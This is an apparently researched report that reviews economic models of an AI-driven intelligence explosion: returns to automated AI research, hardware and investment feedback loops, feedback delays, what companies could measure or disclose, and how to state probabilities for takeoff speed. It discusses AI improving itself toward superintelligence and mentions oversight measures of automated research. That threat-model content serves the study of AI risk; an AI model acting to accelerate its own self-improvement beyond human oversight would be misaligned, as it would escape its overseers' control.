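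The efficiency estimate has less room for error. The model counts only staff as research effort and leaves out experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill, who included compute, estimated that OpenAI's research effort grew 3.2-fold a year. Dividing by that rate instead lowers the efficiency return to about 0.8, so the loop would fade on fixed chips. The staff and efficiency rates also cover different periods, mostly the years since late 2022 for staff and April 2024 to November 2025 for the main efficiency figure.

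When the paper's simulation draws all the inputs at random, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. According to the paper, this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges simply cover the published evidence. In another 37% of cases, AI takes over tasks quickly enough but doesn't get cheaper quickly enough. In only 7%, it gets cheaper quickly enough but doesn't take over tasks quickly enough.

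Human-only tasks can therefore prevent a lasting acceleration, but acceleration can start before full automation. In this model, AI never takes over the last task, yet progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. The model is less suited to describing what happens after full automation, or once AI is better than any person at choosing research directions. It treats this skill as cheaper labor on a single task, whereas in the AI Futures Model it is one of the main causes of takeoff.

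### Loops through hardware and the economy

The efficiency condition is so demanding partly because the model holds the stock of chips fixed. Over several years, AI could help design better chips, and income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such effects by treating research as a network of sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector help research in the others, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

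This means that software research could be part of an explosion even if it couldn't sustain one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and a 0.4% improvement in hardware. A 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.3% in hardware and 0.4% in software. On its own, neither loop sustains itself. Together they do:

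1. A 1% improvement in software grows to 5% through the software loop (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on).
2. That improves hardware by 2% (0.4 × 5), which grows to about 2.9% through the hardware loop.
3. The better hardware then improves software by about 1.1% (0.4 × 2.9), which is more than the 1% at the start, so each trip through both sectors brings a larger gain than the one before.

Burtsev (2026) gets a similar result for companies that learn from one another in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. If ideas spread easily enough, AI progress across the industry can sustain itself even if no company could sustain it alone. A study of a single company's loop, such as Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for Anthropic, would leave out this effect.

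Davidson and colleagues also simulate their model with inputs based on trends in AI progress. When AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, where modeled growth becomes infinite. The simulation doesn't cover how long it takes to automate software research.

The six-year figure is also a poor guide to how growth would change before the singularity, including when it would first look unusual. In the simplest equations that reach infinity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. If they reach infinity in six years, growth is twice its initial rate after three years and ten times its initial rate after about five years and five months. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months, when the equations are least likely to hold. A network with several sectors needn't follow this curve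 exactly.

Davidson and colleagues then add bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do. The result still holds if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The previous model's capability condition is a similar requirement, and its central estimate suggests that automation has been fast enough lately. If automation stalled while people still did a tenth of the work, the ceiling in the earlier table would apply again and the explosion would end.

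The network model and the model with fixed chips can both be right, because they apply to different lengths of time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* holds chips fixed because chip supply is unlikely to respond within the short period that worries most people, but six years is long enough to build chip factories. So a software loop might speed up progress for a few months and then fade, while the larger loop through hardware and investment continues more slowly. Ho and Whitfill's division of r by three also applies only to the short period, because it assumes AI progress brings no additional compute.

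The extra loops make a self-sustaining acceleration possible at values of r that would be too low for software alone, and could let it start earlier. But an acceleration that needs new factories can't happen within months.

### What a delay does to the threshold

A discovery speeds up research only once it is part of a working AI system. In Burtsev's model, the pace of research today therefore depends on how capable AI was some time ago.

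He works out what happens to a small extra improvement, on top of the progress the company would have made anyway. Let x be the size of this extra improvement and τ (tau) the delay. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier equations, its growth is

dx/dt = −h × x(now) + h × R × x(τ ago)

The first term is negative because discoveries get harder to find as research advances. The second term is the help from better AI, which arrives after the delay. R measures the strength of this help relative to the rate at which research gets harder, and after full automation it corresponds to r. The constant h is larger when research as a whole moves faster.

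If R is exactly 1, a constant x makes the two terms cancel, however long the delay is. The threshold for self-sustaining progress therefore doesn't depend on the delay. It doesn't depend on h either, so a company that hires more people or buys more chips moves faster without necessarily getting closer to the threshold.

Above the threshold, the delay greatly affects speed. The table shows how long an extra improvement takes to double in size when R is 2.

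| Pace of research (h, per year) | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 7 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 months |

Without a delay, a company that does research ten times as fast gets ten times the acceleration. With a six-month delay, each trip around the loop takes six months and can at most double the improvement, so no amount of extra research can bring the doubling time below six months. At R = 1.39, the value of r in Chan and colleagues' example, doubling takes a little over two trips, which means at least a year with a six-month delay or about six months with a three-month delay. Burtsev notes that Trammell's limit on parallel work could apply before this one.

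The loop is hard to notice near the threshold. If R is 1.05 and the delay is six months, an extra improvement takes at least seven years to double. Progress would be self-sustaining, but nobody watching the pace of AI could distinguish it from ordinary growth. A delay can therefore make an acceleration seem to start later than it does.

A six-month delay in the feedback loop also doesn't guarantee that a large advance will take at least six months. Burtsev runs several scenarios with this delay and different strengths of feedback. In the most extreme one, AI goes from a level labeled artificial general intelligence to one labeled superintelligence in about five and a half months, less than the delay itself. This is possible because improvements made before the first level are still taking effect. At the other extreme, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but it still shortens the interval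 from 72 years to 53. These numbers illustrate how the equations behave and aren't forecasts. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of both levels because no direct measurements exist.

### Rounds that get shorter

A fixed delay limits how quickly progress can accelerate, but AI may also shorten the delay. Ord argued that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. In Ord's full analysis, growth may not reach infinity in a finite time even if the rounds shrink towards zero. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. The first thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit, so infinitely many rounds never fit into a finite time. They do fit if each round takes, say, 70% as long as the one before.

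The size of the gains matters much less for reaching infinity. If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, the gains can shrink from round to round, as long as their total grows without limit. The standard growth equation can't show this because a larger gain per round and a shorter round have the same effect in it.

Different parts of AI development have very different generation times. Ord says a new technology for making chips may take decades, a better way to train models takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software that guides its own work in seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably run out of improvements soon. The loops that improve the model itself are slower, and Ord thinks each probably has a minimum length.

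Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each round doubles the capability of AI, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per round, infinitely many rounds would fit into 40 months. If every round must take at least a month, the first seven still take about 37 months in total. After that, doublings come once a month and no longer speed up. Even so, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in the following year, compared with twofold in the first.

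Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. AI capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. The growth rate rises only in the second phase, as AI takes over the research and the rounds shorten. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than at first. It finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

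Waiting time doesn't prevent an acceleration from starting, but it makes infinite growth much less likely and may limit the pace. Rising growth rates don't imply that growth will soon become infinite. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. The maximum pace could also be fast. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year.

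## Which parameters could be measured before full automation

Some of the disputed numbers in takeoff models are already in AI companies' accounts but have not been published. Measuring others would require experiments that nobody has run. A few depend on conditions that will not exist until a takeoff is under way, so they could not be measured in advance even with more disclosure or funding.

### What companies could report now

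Any estimate of r needs two growth rates, one for algorithmic efficiency and one for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show how a company could calculate the growth rate of research effort from its own accounts. The company needs to know how its research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each of these inputs is growing. Research effort grows at the spending-weighted average of the three rates.

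Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff take 30% of the research budget and double each year, experiments take 50% and triple, and AI researchers take 20% and grow tenfold. Research effort then grows about 3.4-fold a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the same year, r is about 0.9. Someone who knew only about the staff and the experiments would calculate growth of 2.6-fold and an r of about 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1 rather than below it.

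Outsiders are in roughly that position. Even their estimates of company staff include people who do no research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior.

A company could also publish its total research spending, but it would have to adjust for price changes. Compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't, and no standard price index fits that mix. For example, a company might triple its spending, with two thirds going to compute and the rest to wages. If compute became 30% cheaper and wages rose by 10% over the same period, its research effort grew about 3.7-fold.

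The growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain because companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024. If outsiders think a new model took half as much compute as it did, they will attribute the difference to better algorithms, and a threefold improvement over one year will look sixfold. If research effort tripled over the same year, that error alone would raise the estimate of r from 1 to 1.6.

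Companies could report all these numbers now, because they need them to pay staff and schedule chips. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, judge that companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, the uses of compute and compute's share of research spending. Secrecy is the larger obstacle, since the figures could help competitors. The paper suggests that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would work quite well for estimating r, because ideas spread between companies, but they would not show whether a single company was pulling ahead.

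Separating β from λ requires a sudden change in research effort, such as OpenAI's recent surge in compute for internal coding. Frequent reports might help, because quarterly figures for every input and for algorithmic efficiency, before and after the surge, would show how strongly progress responded.

### Indicators of how far automation has gone

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures in all. Many concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control what AI does in research. Several others would show how much of the research AI has taken over:

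- Software could record how researchers divide their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, though the software would miss any thinking done away from a screen.
- Companies could list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.
- After each major decision, such as launching a training run, staff could report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation. They might understate its role to protect their reputations.
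- A falling number of researchers would suggest that AI is replacing them. This sign could come very late, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still depend on them, and companies may keep hiring until then.

None of these measures shows how research progress changes as AI becomes more capable. For example, a company could let AI make more of its decisions and get worse ones. The measures are more useful for dating the start of a takeoff than for predicting its speed.

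Measurements of AI research would be hard to compare across companies that describe the work differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, proposes a shared list of research tasks. Surveys could then cover the same tasks at every company, and companies could sort their usage logs into categories such as writing experiment code or choosing the next experiment.

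### What companies have published and withheld

Companies have published far more about automation since the spring of 2026, but mostly about how much they use AI, as with OpenAI's count of agent-workdays. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has also released figures on contributors' productivity, the resources it uses and its ability to oversee AI agents. It has not said what values of these measures would lead it to limit automation.

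The numbers needed to interpret published figures are often missing. OpenAI said that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be 1% or 50%, which would imply very different strengths for the feedback loop. Spending on training data is almost as hard to determine, although outsiders might estimate part of it from the companies that sell the data.

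Some questions that can't be answered from public figures can be answered with a company's internal data. For its report on Anthropic, METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, according to the website Globaia. METR could therefore rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration. It also concluded that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Because of Anthropic's redactions, other forecasters have to take much of this on trust.

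Better estimates of how much AI helps with research are also possible. Redwood Research, which doubts Anthropic's published estimates, thinks measuring this inside a company would be hard but doable.

The law requires little of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including laws in California and New York and a European code of practice, either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies for research or don't specify which figures to report. They want governments to consider requiring reports on the spending split, the pace of algorithmic progress and evidence on bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

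### Randomizing compute and labor

Even full accounts would not show how well labor can replace experimental compute, because the two have grown together at every leading company. Comparing existing teams would also mix up the effect of chips with the effect of talent, since managers presumably give the most chips to the teams they trust most.

Ho and Whitfill propose a trial that assigns compute budgets at random, which would avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues would also randomize the amount of labor. They call this design expensive and list two cheaper ones.

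The cheapest way to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is to survey research managers. They would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If σ is 1, the first two gains multiply to give the third. If σ is below 1, their product is smaller than the third, because doubling either input raises progress by a larger factor when the other is doubled too.

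In practice, managers would have to estimate a hypothetical gain to within three percentage points, which none can do. Suppose that researchers and compute matter equally and that doubling both would double the pace of progress. If a manager says that doubling only the researchers would bring 41% more progress, that implies a ρ near 0 and almost no ceiling on a software loop, whereas an answer of 38% implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a low ceiling.

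A randomized trial that only doubled labor would have the same problem. Under the same assumptions, the table shows how many times faster research would go with more labor but no more compute.

| ρ | Twice the labor | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If equally equipped teams typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.6, a trial that doubled labor would need roughly 3,500 teams in each group to distinguish a ρ of 0 from −0.4. A trial that multiplied labor by ten would need about 30 teams in each group, and one that multiplied it by 100 would need only a handful.

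The other cheap design uses AI agents in place of human researchers. A company can give a team 100 times as many agents, which it could not do with human researchers, and an increase that large reaches the range where the possible values of ρ have clearly different effects. The design also varies the kind of labor that a takeoff would add.

The main weakness of an experiment that gives research teams extra AI agents is that a disappointing result would have several possible explanations. The extra agents might achieve little because experiments are scarce, because so many agents can't usefully work in parallel, or because today's agents lack judgment. Giving some of the teams more compute as well would help, because if the extra agents then became productive, compute was the bottleneck.

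A trial of a few months could also end before the reorganization of research that Davidson expects to raise σ.

### Testing scale, data and better models

Researchers could measure how well small experiments predict results in large models by taking improvements that work in small training runs and testing each one again at ten, 100 and 1,000 times the size. The more of the gains survive at larger sizes, the less a shortage of compute would hold back a software loop.

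The last test is the decisive one, but Ho and Whitfill point out that testing at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. Those companies may already have much of the evidence, because they must decide which ideas to include in each new model. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would show how much of past software progress depended on growing compute.

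Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to isolate the role of data. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both their algorithms and their training text. Researchers could instead train an old model design on new data and a new design on old data. If the old design with new data achieved most of the gain, better data would explain most of the progress. Ho and Whitfill say this result could lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion. It would be weaker grounds for lowering the estimate if AI systems had produced the new data.

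A different trial could measure the research response. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomized study of what extra AI capability adds to productivity. Such a study could give some researchers the latest model and others an older one. Everyone would still have AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's trial.

The difference between newer and older models in their effect on research productivity should be large enough to detect. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model from nine months ago is about ten points behind a current one. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, the self-sustaining threshold, research would be about four times as productive with the newer model as with the older one, or 2.4 times at the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Measuring research output would be harder, since a valuable result may take months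 to recognize.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, because even a precisely measured parameter can be used in the wrong equation. One critic of their proposal would rather study what makes real research tasks hard to automate, such as how many examples AI needs to learn something and whether it can keep learning on the job.

### Signs that would count either way

Some evidence may arrive without a planned experiment. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, lists developments that would make its author expect software alone to produce superintelligence quickly. The table gives the main ones and how strong the author considers each as evidence.

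| Sign | Strength | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong | Chip growth has to slow first |
| Researchers with little compute, such as academics, keep making large contributions | Strong | Leading companies may have made the same discoveries in secret |
| Findings from small experiments work at large scale | Strong | The final test needs a large training run |
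| Companies with less compute keep up through talent | Medium | Companies also learn from each other |
| AI greatly speeds up coding | Weak | Research taste will probably matter more after full automation |

The first sign is the most useful because its opposite would also be informative. If progress slowed in step with the supply of chips, that would be evidence that labor alone can't sustain the feedback loop. The coding figures that companies publish most readily are among the least useful signs.

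The author expects only weak evidence on whether returns will hold up later in a takeoff. A steady rate of major inventions would be some evidence that they will, but people often recognize such inventions only years later, as they did with the transformer.

### What nobody can observe in advance

The returns to research with vastly more labor than today could be only partly measured before full automation. The models have never been tested under such conditions. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year, while Davidson and Houlden apply a similar model to a 900-fold jump in research labor. Trials with large groups of agents would come closer to the conditions in the forecasts, but those agents would be weaker than the expert-level researchers the forecasts assume.

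The same problem affects σ. Suppose a trial found that σ was exactly 1 up to 100 times today's labor. If both inputs were equally important, research would be ten times as fast at that level. With 1,000 times the labor, research would be about 32 times as fast if σ stayed at 1, but it might stay near ten times as fast if a shortage of experiments took hold just beyond the tested range. The trial would have given the same result in both cases.

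Every improvement in software proves that its limit is at least that high, but a run of failures could mean either that software is near its limit or that researchers haven't had the right idea. Efficiency figures don't help much to locate the limit because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, systems can reach a score of 50% on a test more efficiently every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

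The LessWrong post suggests looking to neuroscience, where evidence that the brain uses much more efficient learning methods than AI does would show that AI has room to improve. Such evidence could support Davidson and Houlden's estimate up to human efficiency. The rest of the estimate concerns learners more efficient than any person, and no working example of one exists.

A commenter on the post argued that we may be able to learn almost nothing about a takeoff from present evidence. An explosion might depend on some ingredient of research that people can't increase but AI eventually can, such as the ability to form good theories from very few experiments. Measuring human research would then be like predicting how fast a new virus will spread by counting the years before it appeared. Each new generation of AI that fails to set off an explosion would show only that its abilities weren't enough.

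The author replied that early automated researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them. Low returns now would therefore make an explosion less likely, because the loop would be hard to start. That is a good reason to measure today's returns, but it applies mainly to the beginning of a takeoff. The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030, but CSET warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If the commenter is right about the hidden ingredient, the decisive evidence will come only from the AI systems that start to increase it.

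## Whether takeoff speed can be given a probability

Measurements made before full automation will leave gaps that forecasters have to fill with judgment. Some people think the result is still a probability, and that anyone who has to act on a forecast needs a probability. Others think such a number misleads everyone except the person who came up with it. A compromise is to publish ranges, conditional forecasts or scenarios.

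### The case for stating a probability

A probability can express how strongly someone believes something, even without a long record of similar cases. Bets are one way to measure that strength. If you think a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if one happens.

The prices have to be consistent. Suppose you would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if takeoff is fast, and 80 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Someone could sell you both for $1.10, and you would get back one dollar whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Many conclude that a rational person's beliefs have to follow the rules of probability, because otherwise they would allow a sure loss.

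Decisions also require a probability, at least implicitly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save it $5 billion in a fast takeoff. If it cares only about expected cost, it should spend the money when the chance of a fast takeoff is above 20%. A government that refuses to estimate that chance still has to either spend the money or keep it, so it acts as if the chance were above or below 20%.

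The same approach works for the inputs of a model. A forecaster who is unsure about the returns to research, r, can assign probabilities to a range of values, do the same for the other inputs, and have a computer calculate what they imply together. Davidson defended his simulation with Houlden by saying that without it he would have understood the implications of his own guesses less well, and other people couldn't have tried theirs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that a model makes it easier to take account of new data later.

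Combining beliefs takes judgment too. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being strong enough to keep speeding up AI progress by itself. It puts the chance at 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI and robots also build them.

For software and chip design together, Forethought's figure is 75%. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one is strong enough would be 82.5% (1 − 0.5 × 0.35). If the software loop could be strong enough only when the chip-design loop was too, the chance would be 65%. Forethought expects the loops to be related, because if extra intelligence turns out not to help much with research, both will be weak. (It also adds the strengths of the loops, so two loops that are too weak separately might be enough together.)

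The rules of probability make beliefs consistent but not accurate. Someone who gives a fast takeoff 5% and a slow one 95% is as consistent as someone with the opposite numbers. Forethought calls its own percentages very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues describe "vast uncertainty in both the data and model" behind their calibration. A forecaster can reasonably hold a probability despite this uncertainty, but other people may not have a good reason to adopt it.

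### Guesses that look like measurements

One critic of Davidson and Houlden's simulation thought its formal presentation would mislead readers. The critic argued that the paper had far more detail and statistics than its evidence could support. For example, it estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The critic asked why the upper figure wasn't 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly limit it. Many people interested in takeoff won't read the whole paper and may assume that such a technical forecast has strong evidence behind it.

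Davidson partly agreed. He replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated each input from several angles. But he accepted that the limits of software were much more uncertain than the simulation allowed. He added caveats and removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

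He disputed that the paper had no evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of AI progress correspond to about ten orders of magnitude in efficiency, which is more than many technologies have gained in their whole history. That record is a reason to doubt that software would improve so much before r fell below 1.

A poor input affects some results more than others. Raising the limit on software improvement barely changes the 60% estimate for fitting three years of progress into one, so the critic's point counts much more against the 20% estimate for fitting ten years into one. Admitting more uncertainty about the limits also makes an extreme explosion more likely, so a cautious reader can't simply lower all the estimates.

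In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Manski (2020) criticizes researchers who state results more firmly than their evidence allows. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how new laws will affect the federal deficit. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range.

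Manski suggests that the office publish a low and a high prediction, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Economists have told him that clients want a single number and that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds little evidence that this is true of people in general.

Takeoff forecasters often do what Manski recommends. Davidson's range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, for example, runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A more relevant problem is what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", where researchers start from different assumptions and confidently reach contradictory results. Two teams can do this even when both give full probability distributions, if each distribution depends on an equation the other team rejects.

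Manski's remedy is to start with weak assumptions that most people find credible, see what follows, and then add stronger ones. For a software loop, one could start with the published estimates of r, which range from well below 1 to well above it. That range doesn't show whether progress would speed up. Adding the assumption that labor accounts for only a third of research effort puts most of the estimates below 1. Readers who reject that assumption can see that they don't have to accept the conclusion.

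### When the equations are wrong

Even a wide range of inputs can't correct a faulty equation. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with an imaginary fish pond. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice predicts next week's population with the equation

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The true equation is slightly different, but its prediction for the following week never differs from the apprentice's by more than about 0.005.

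The apprentice doesn't know exactly how many fish there are, so he starts with 1,024 possible values and calculates what happens to each, much as takeoff forecasters do with their inputs. After two and four weeks, his range of predictions roughly matches the range from the true equation. After eight weeks the two ranges hardly overlap, and he gives a very low probability to what actually happens. Someone with the true equation and the same uncertainty about the starting number would have had useful probabilities throughout.

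Frigg and colleagues call it the hawkmoth effect when a tiny error in a model's equation ruins a forecast. In the better-known butterfly effect, the tiny error is in the starting point.

Frigg and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of averaging many models' predictions, because nobody can list all the possible models or find a natural way to divide belief among infinitely many equations. The true equation may also be missing from whatever list is used. They conclude that people shouldn't base decisions on probabilities taken directly from a flawed nonlinear model, though the model may still help them understand the process.

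Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, consider most of these claims overstated. Frigg and colleagues had climate models in mind, but Winsberg and Goodwin argue that the pond is a weak analogy for them. A climate projection estimates how long-run averages will change if, for example, greenhouse gases increase, so it doesn't depend on exact starting conditions the way a weather forecast depends on today's weather.

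Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, object that the argument would count against most mathematical models in science, since most are nonlinear and have some error in their equations. These include the models scientists need to show that people are changing the climate. They also argue that the mathematics Frigg and colleagues rely on doesn't show that small errors usually have such large effects. Frigg and Smith have since replied that these criticisms fail.

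In the standard growth equation for AI research, unlike in the fish pond, a small error in r barely changes a forecast of the next few years. Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. If r is 0.99, progress keeps slowing down, while if r is 1.01, the equation has software quality reaching infinity in a finite time. Yet the first ten doublings take about 46 months with the lower value and 44 with the higher one.

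But the errors in takeoff models may be large. With 1,000 times today's research labor, using the manufacturing value of σ instead of 1 cuts the gain from 32-fold to about fivefold. An error of that size can ruin a forecast even without a hawkmoth effect.

Winsberg and Goodwin give good reasons not to reject every probability from an imperfect model, but their defense of climate models doesn't help takeoff forecasters much. Climate scientists can compare their models with observations of the climate, whereas takeoff forecasters want to predict the course of a single event that hasn't happened. The probabilities from takeoff models therefore still need evidence of their own.

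### Ranges, conditions and scenarios

Frigg and colleagues also suggest a way to use a flawed model without fully trusting its probabilities. They imagine that the apprentice opens a casino for bets on the fish. If he takes his odds straight from the model, he goes broke, because he offers huge payouts on events to which the model wrongly assigns a probability near zero.

The seller does better if he sets a minimum price for tickets that pay one dollar. With a minimum of 20 cents, a ticket on an event that the model considers 95% likely costs 95 cents, and a ticket against it costs 20 cents instead of five. In simulations, a minimum of five cents stopped five of seven gamblers from making money, and a minimum of 20 cents stopped all seven.

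The two prices amount to a range rather than a single probability, because they add up to $1.15. Selling a ticket against the event for 20 cents has the same effect as buying a ticket on it for 80 cents, so the apprentice is treating the chance of the event as somewhere between 80% and 95%. A Dutch book doesn't work against him, because he sells tickets at these prices but doesn't buy them.

Philosophers call a probability given as a range an imprecise probability. Someone might give a range because several models seem reasonable but produce different answers. Davidson's 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software alone could be an example.

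A range is often enough for a decision. If preparations cost $1 billion and would save $20 billion in a fast takeoff, they are worthwhile at any probability above 5%, which includes the whole range from 10% to 40%. If they would save only $5 billion, the threshold is 20%, which falls inside the range, so the government needs another rule, such as choosing the option that does best at the least favorable probability in the range. The ends of the range are also guesses, and choosing between a lower end of 5% and one of 10% may be no easier than choosing a single number.

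Averages can be misleading when models disagree sharply. Suppose one model predicts a takeoff of about one year, another predicts about ten, and a forecaster finds them equally plausible. The average is five and a half years, which is almost impossible under either model. Planners who relied on it would think they had time for a four-year safety project. That project would finish three years late if the one-year model is right, while the ten-year model would have left time for a much more thorough one.

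An average probability can hide the same disagreement. If the two models give a 90% and a 2% chance that takeoff lasts less than two years, the average is 46%. For a single bet today, this is equivalent to a 46% chance that a slightly bent coin lands heads. But evidence about which model is right could move the takeoff forecast to 90% or 2%, whereas studying the coin wouldn't change its odds much. Planners who see only the average won't know how valuable that evidence would be.

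A defender of ordinary probabilities can answer that forecasters should publish the whole distribution, which would have one peak near one year and another near ten. That would reveal the disagreement, but the relative height of the peaks would still depend on how much the forecaster trusts each of the two models.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of these guesses by stating what has to happen first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked people how likely various disasters were under specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing the answers across scenarios gives a partial estimate of how much danger rapid progress adds, even if respondents disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

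Scenarios without probabilities require even less agreement, since each one only has to be possible. But planners have limited money and must decide how much to spend preparing for each one. If they divide it equally, they give an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one.

### What forecasters say when asked

For a pilot survey of acceleration, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years to match.

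The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR considers the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, and some may have understood the questions differently.

The table compares these answers with other forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | Effective compute grows as much in two years as from 2018 to 2024, before 2029 | 20% |
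| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | The same | 8% |
| Forethought | The software loop alone keeps speeding up progress after full automation | About 50% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Progress keeps speeding up after the initial jump from full automation | About 60% |
| Davidson | Software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year | 10–40% |
| Lifland | Less than a year passes between the Automated Coder and superintelligence | 30% |

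Someone could accept both METR's 20% and Forethought's 50%. METR's question allows for AI not automating research in time, while Forethought's figure assumes full automation and ignores regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress. If full automation has a 40% chance of arriving early enough and would then have a 50% chance of causing a threefold acceleration, and nothing else could cause one, the overall chance is 20%.

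Equal percentages can also refer to different events. Another researcher put the chance of a software-only "singularity" at roughly 50% too, but he meant an improvement of more than 500-fold beyond the existing trend, while Forethought requires only that each advance take less time than the one before.

Some survey results aren't probabilities of events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would later say that AI in 2030 most closely matched each of several scenarios. For one scenario, the average answer was 23%. The institute originally reported this as the scenario's probability, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

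The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys include forecasts of some inputs to a takeoff. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's hyperscale data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expected 86, which is not a statistically significant difference. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028.

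### Different inputs or different models

These forecasts could differ because people expect different values for the inputs or because they have different models of what follows from those values. METR's pilot has evidence for both.

METR also asked participants to suppose that AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concluded that most of the disagreement between the two groups had been about whether AI would become that capable. With so few participants, though, one or two people could move a median by several points.

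Another question asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts surveyed now considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Unless they understood the question differently, they had different models, even if only informal ones, of how much automation would speed up research.

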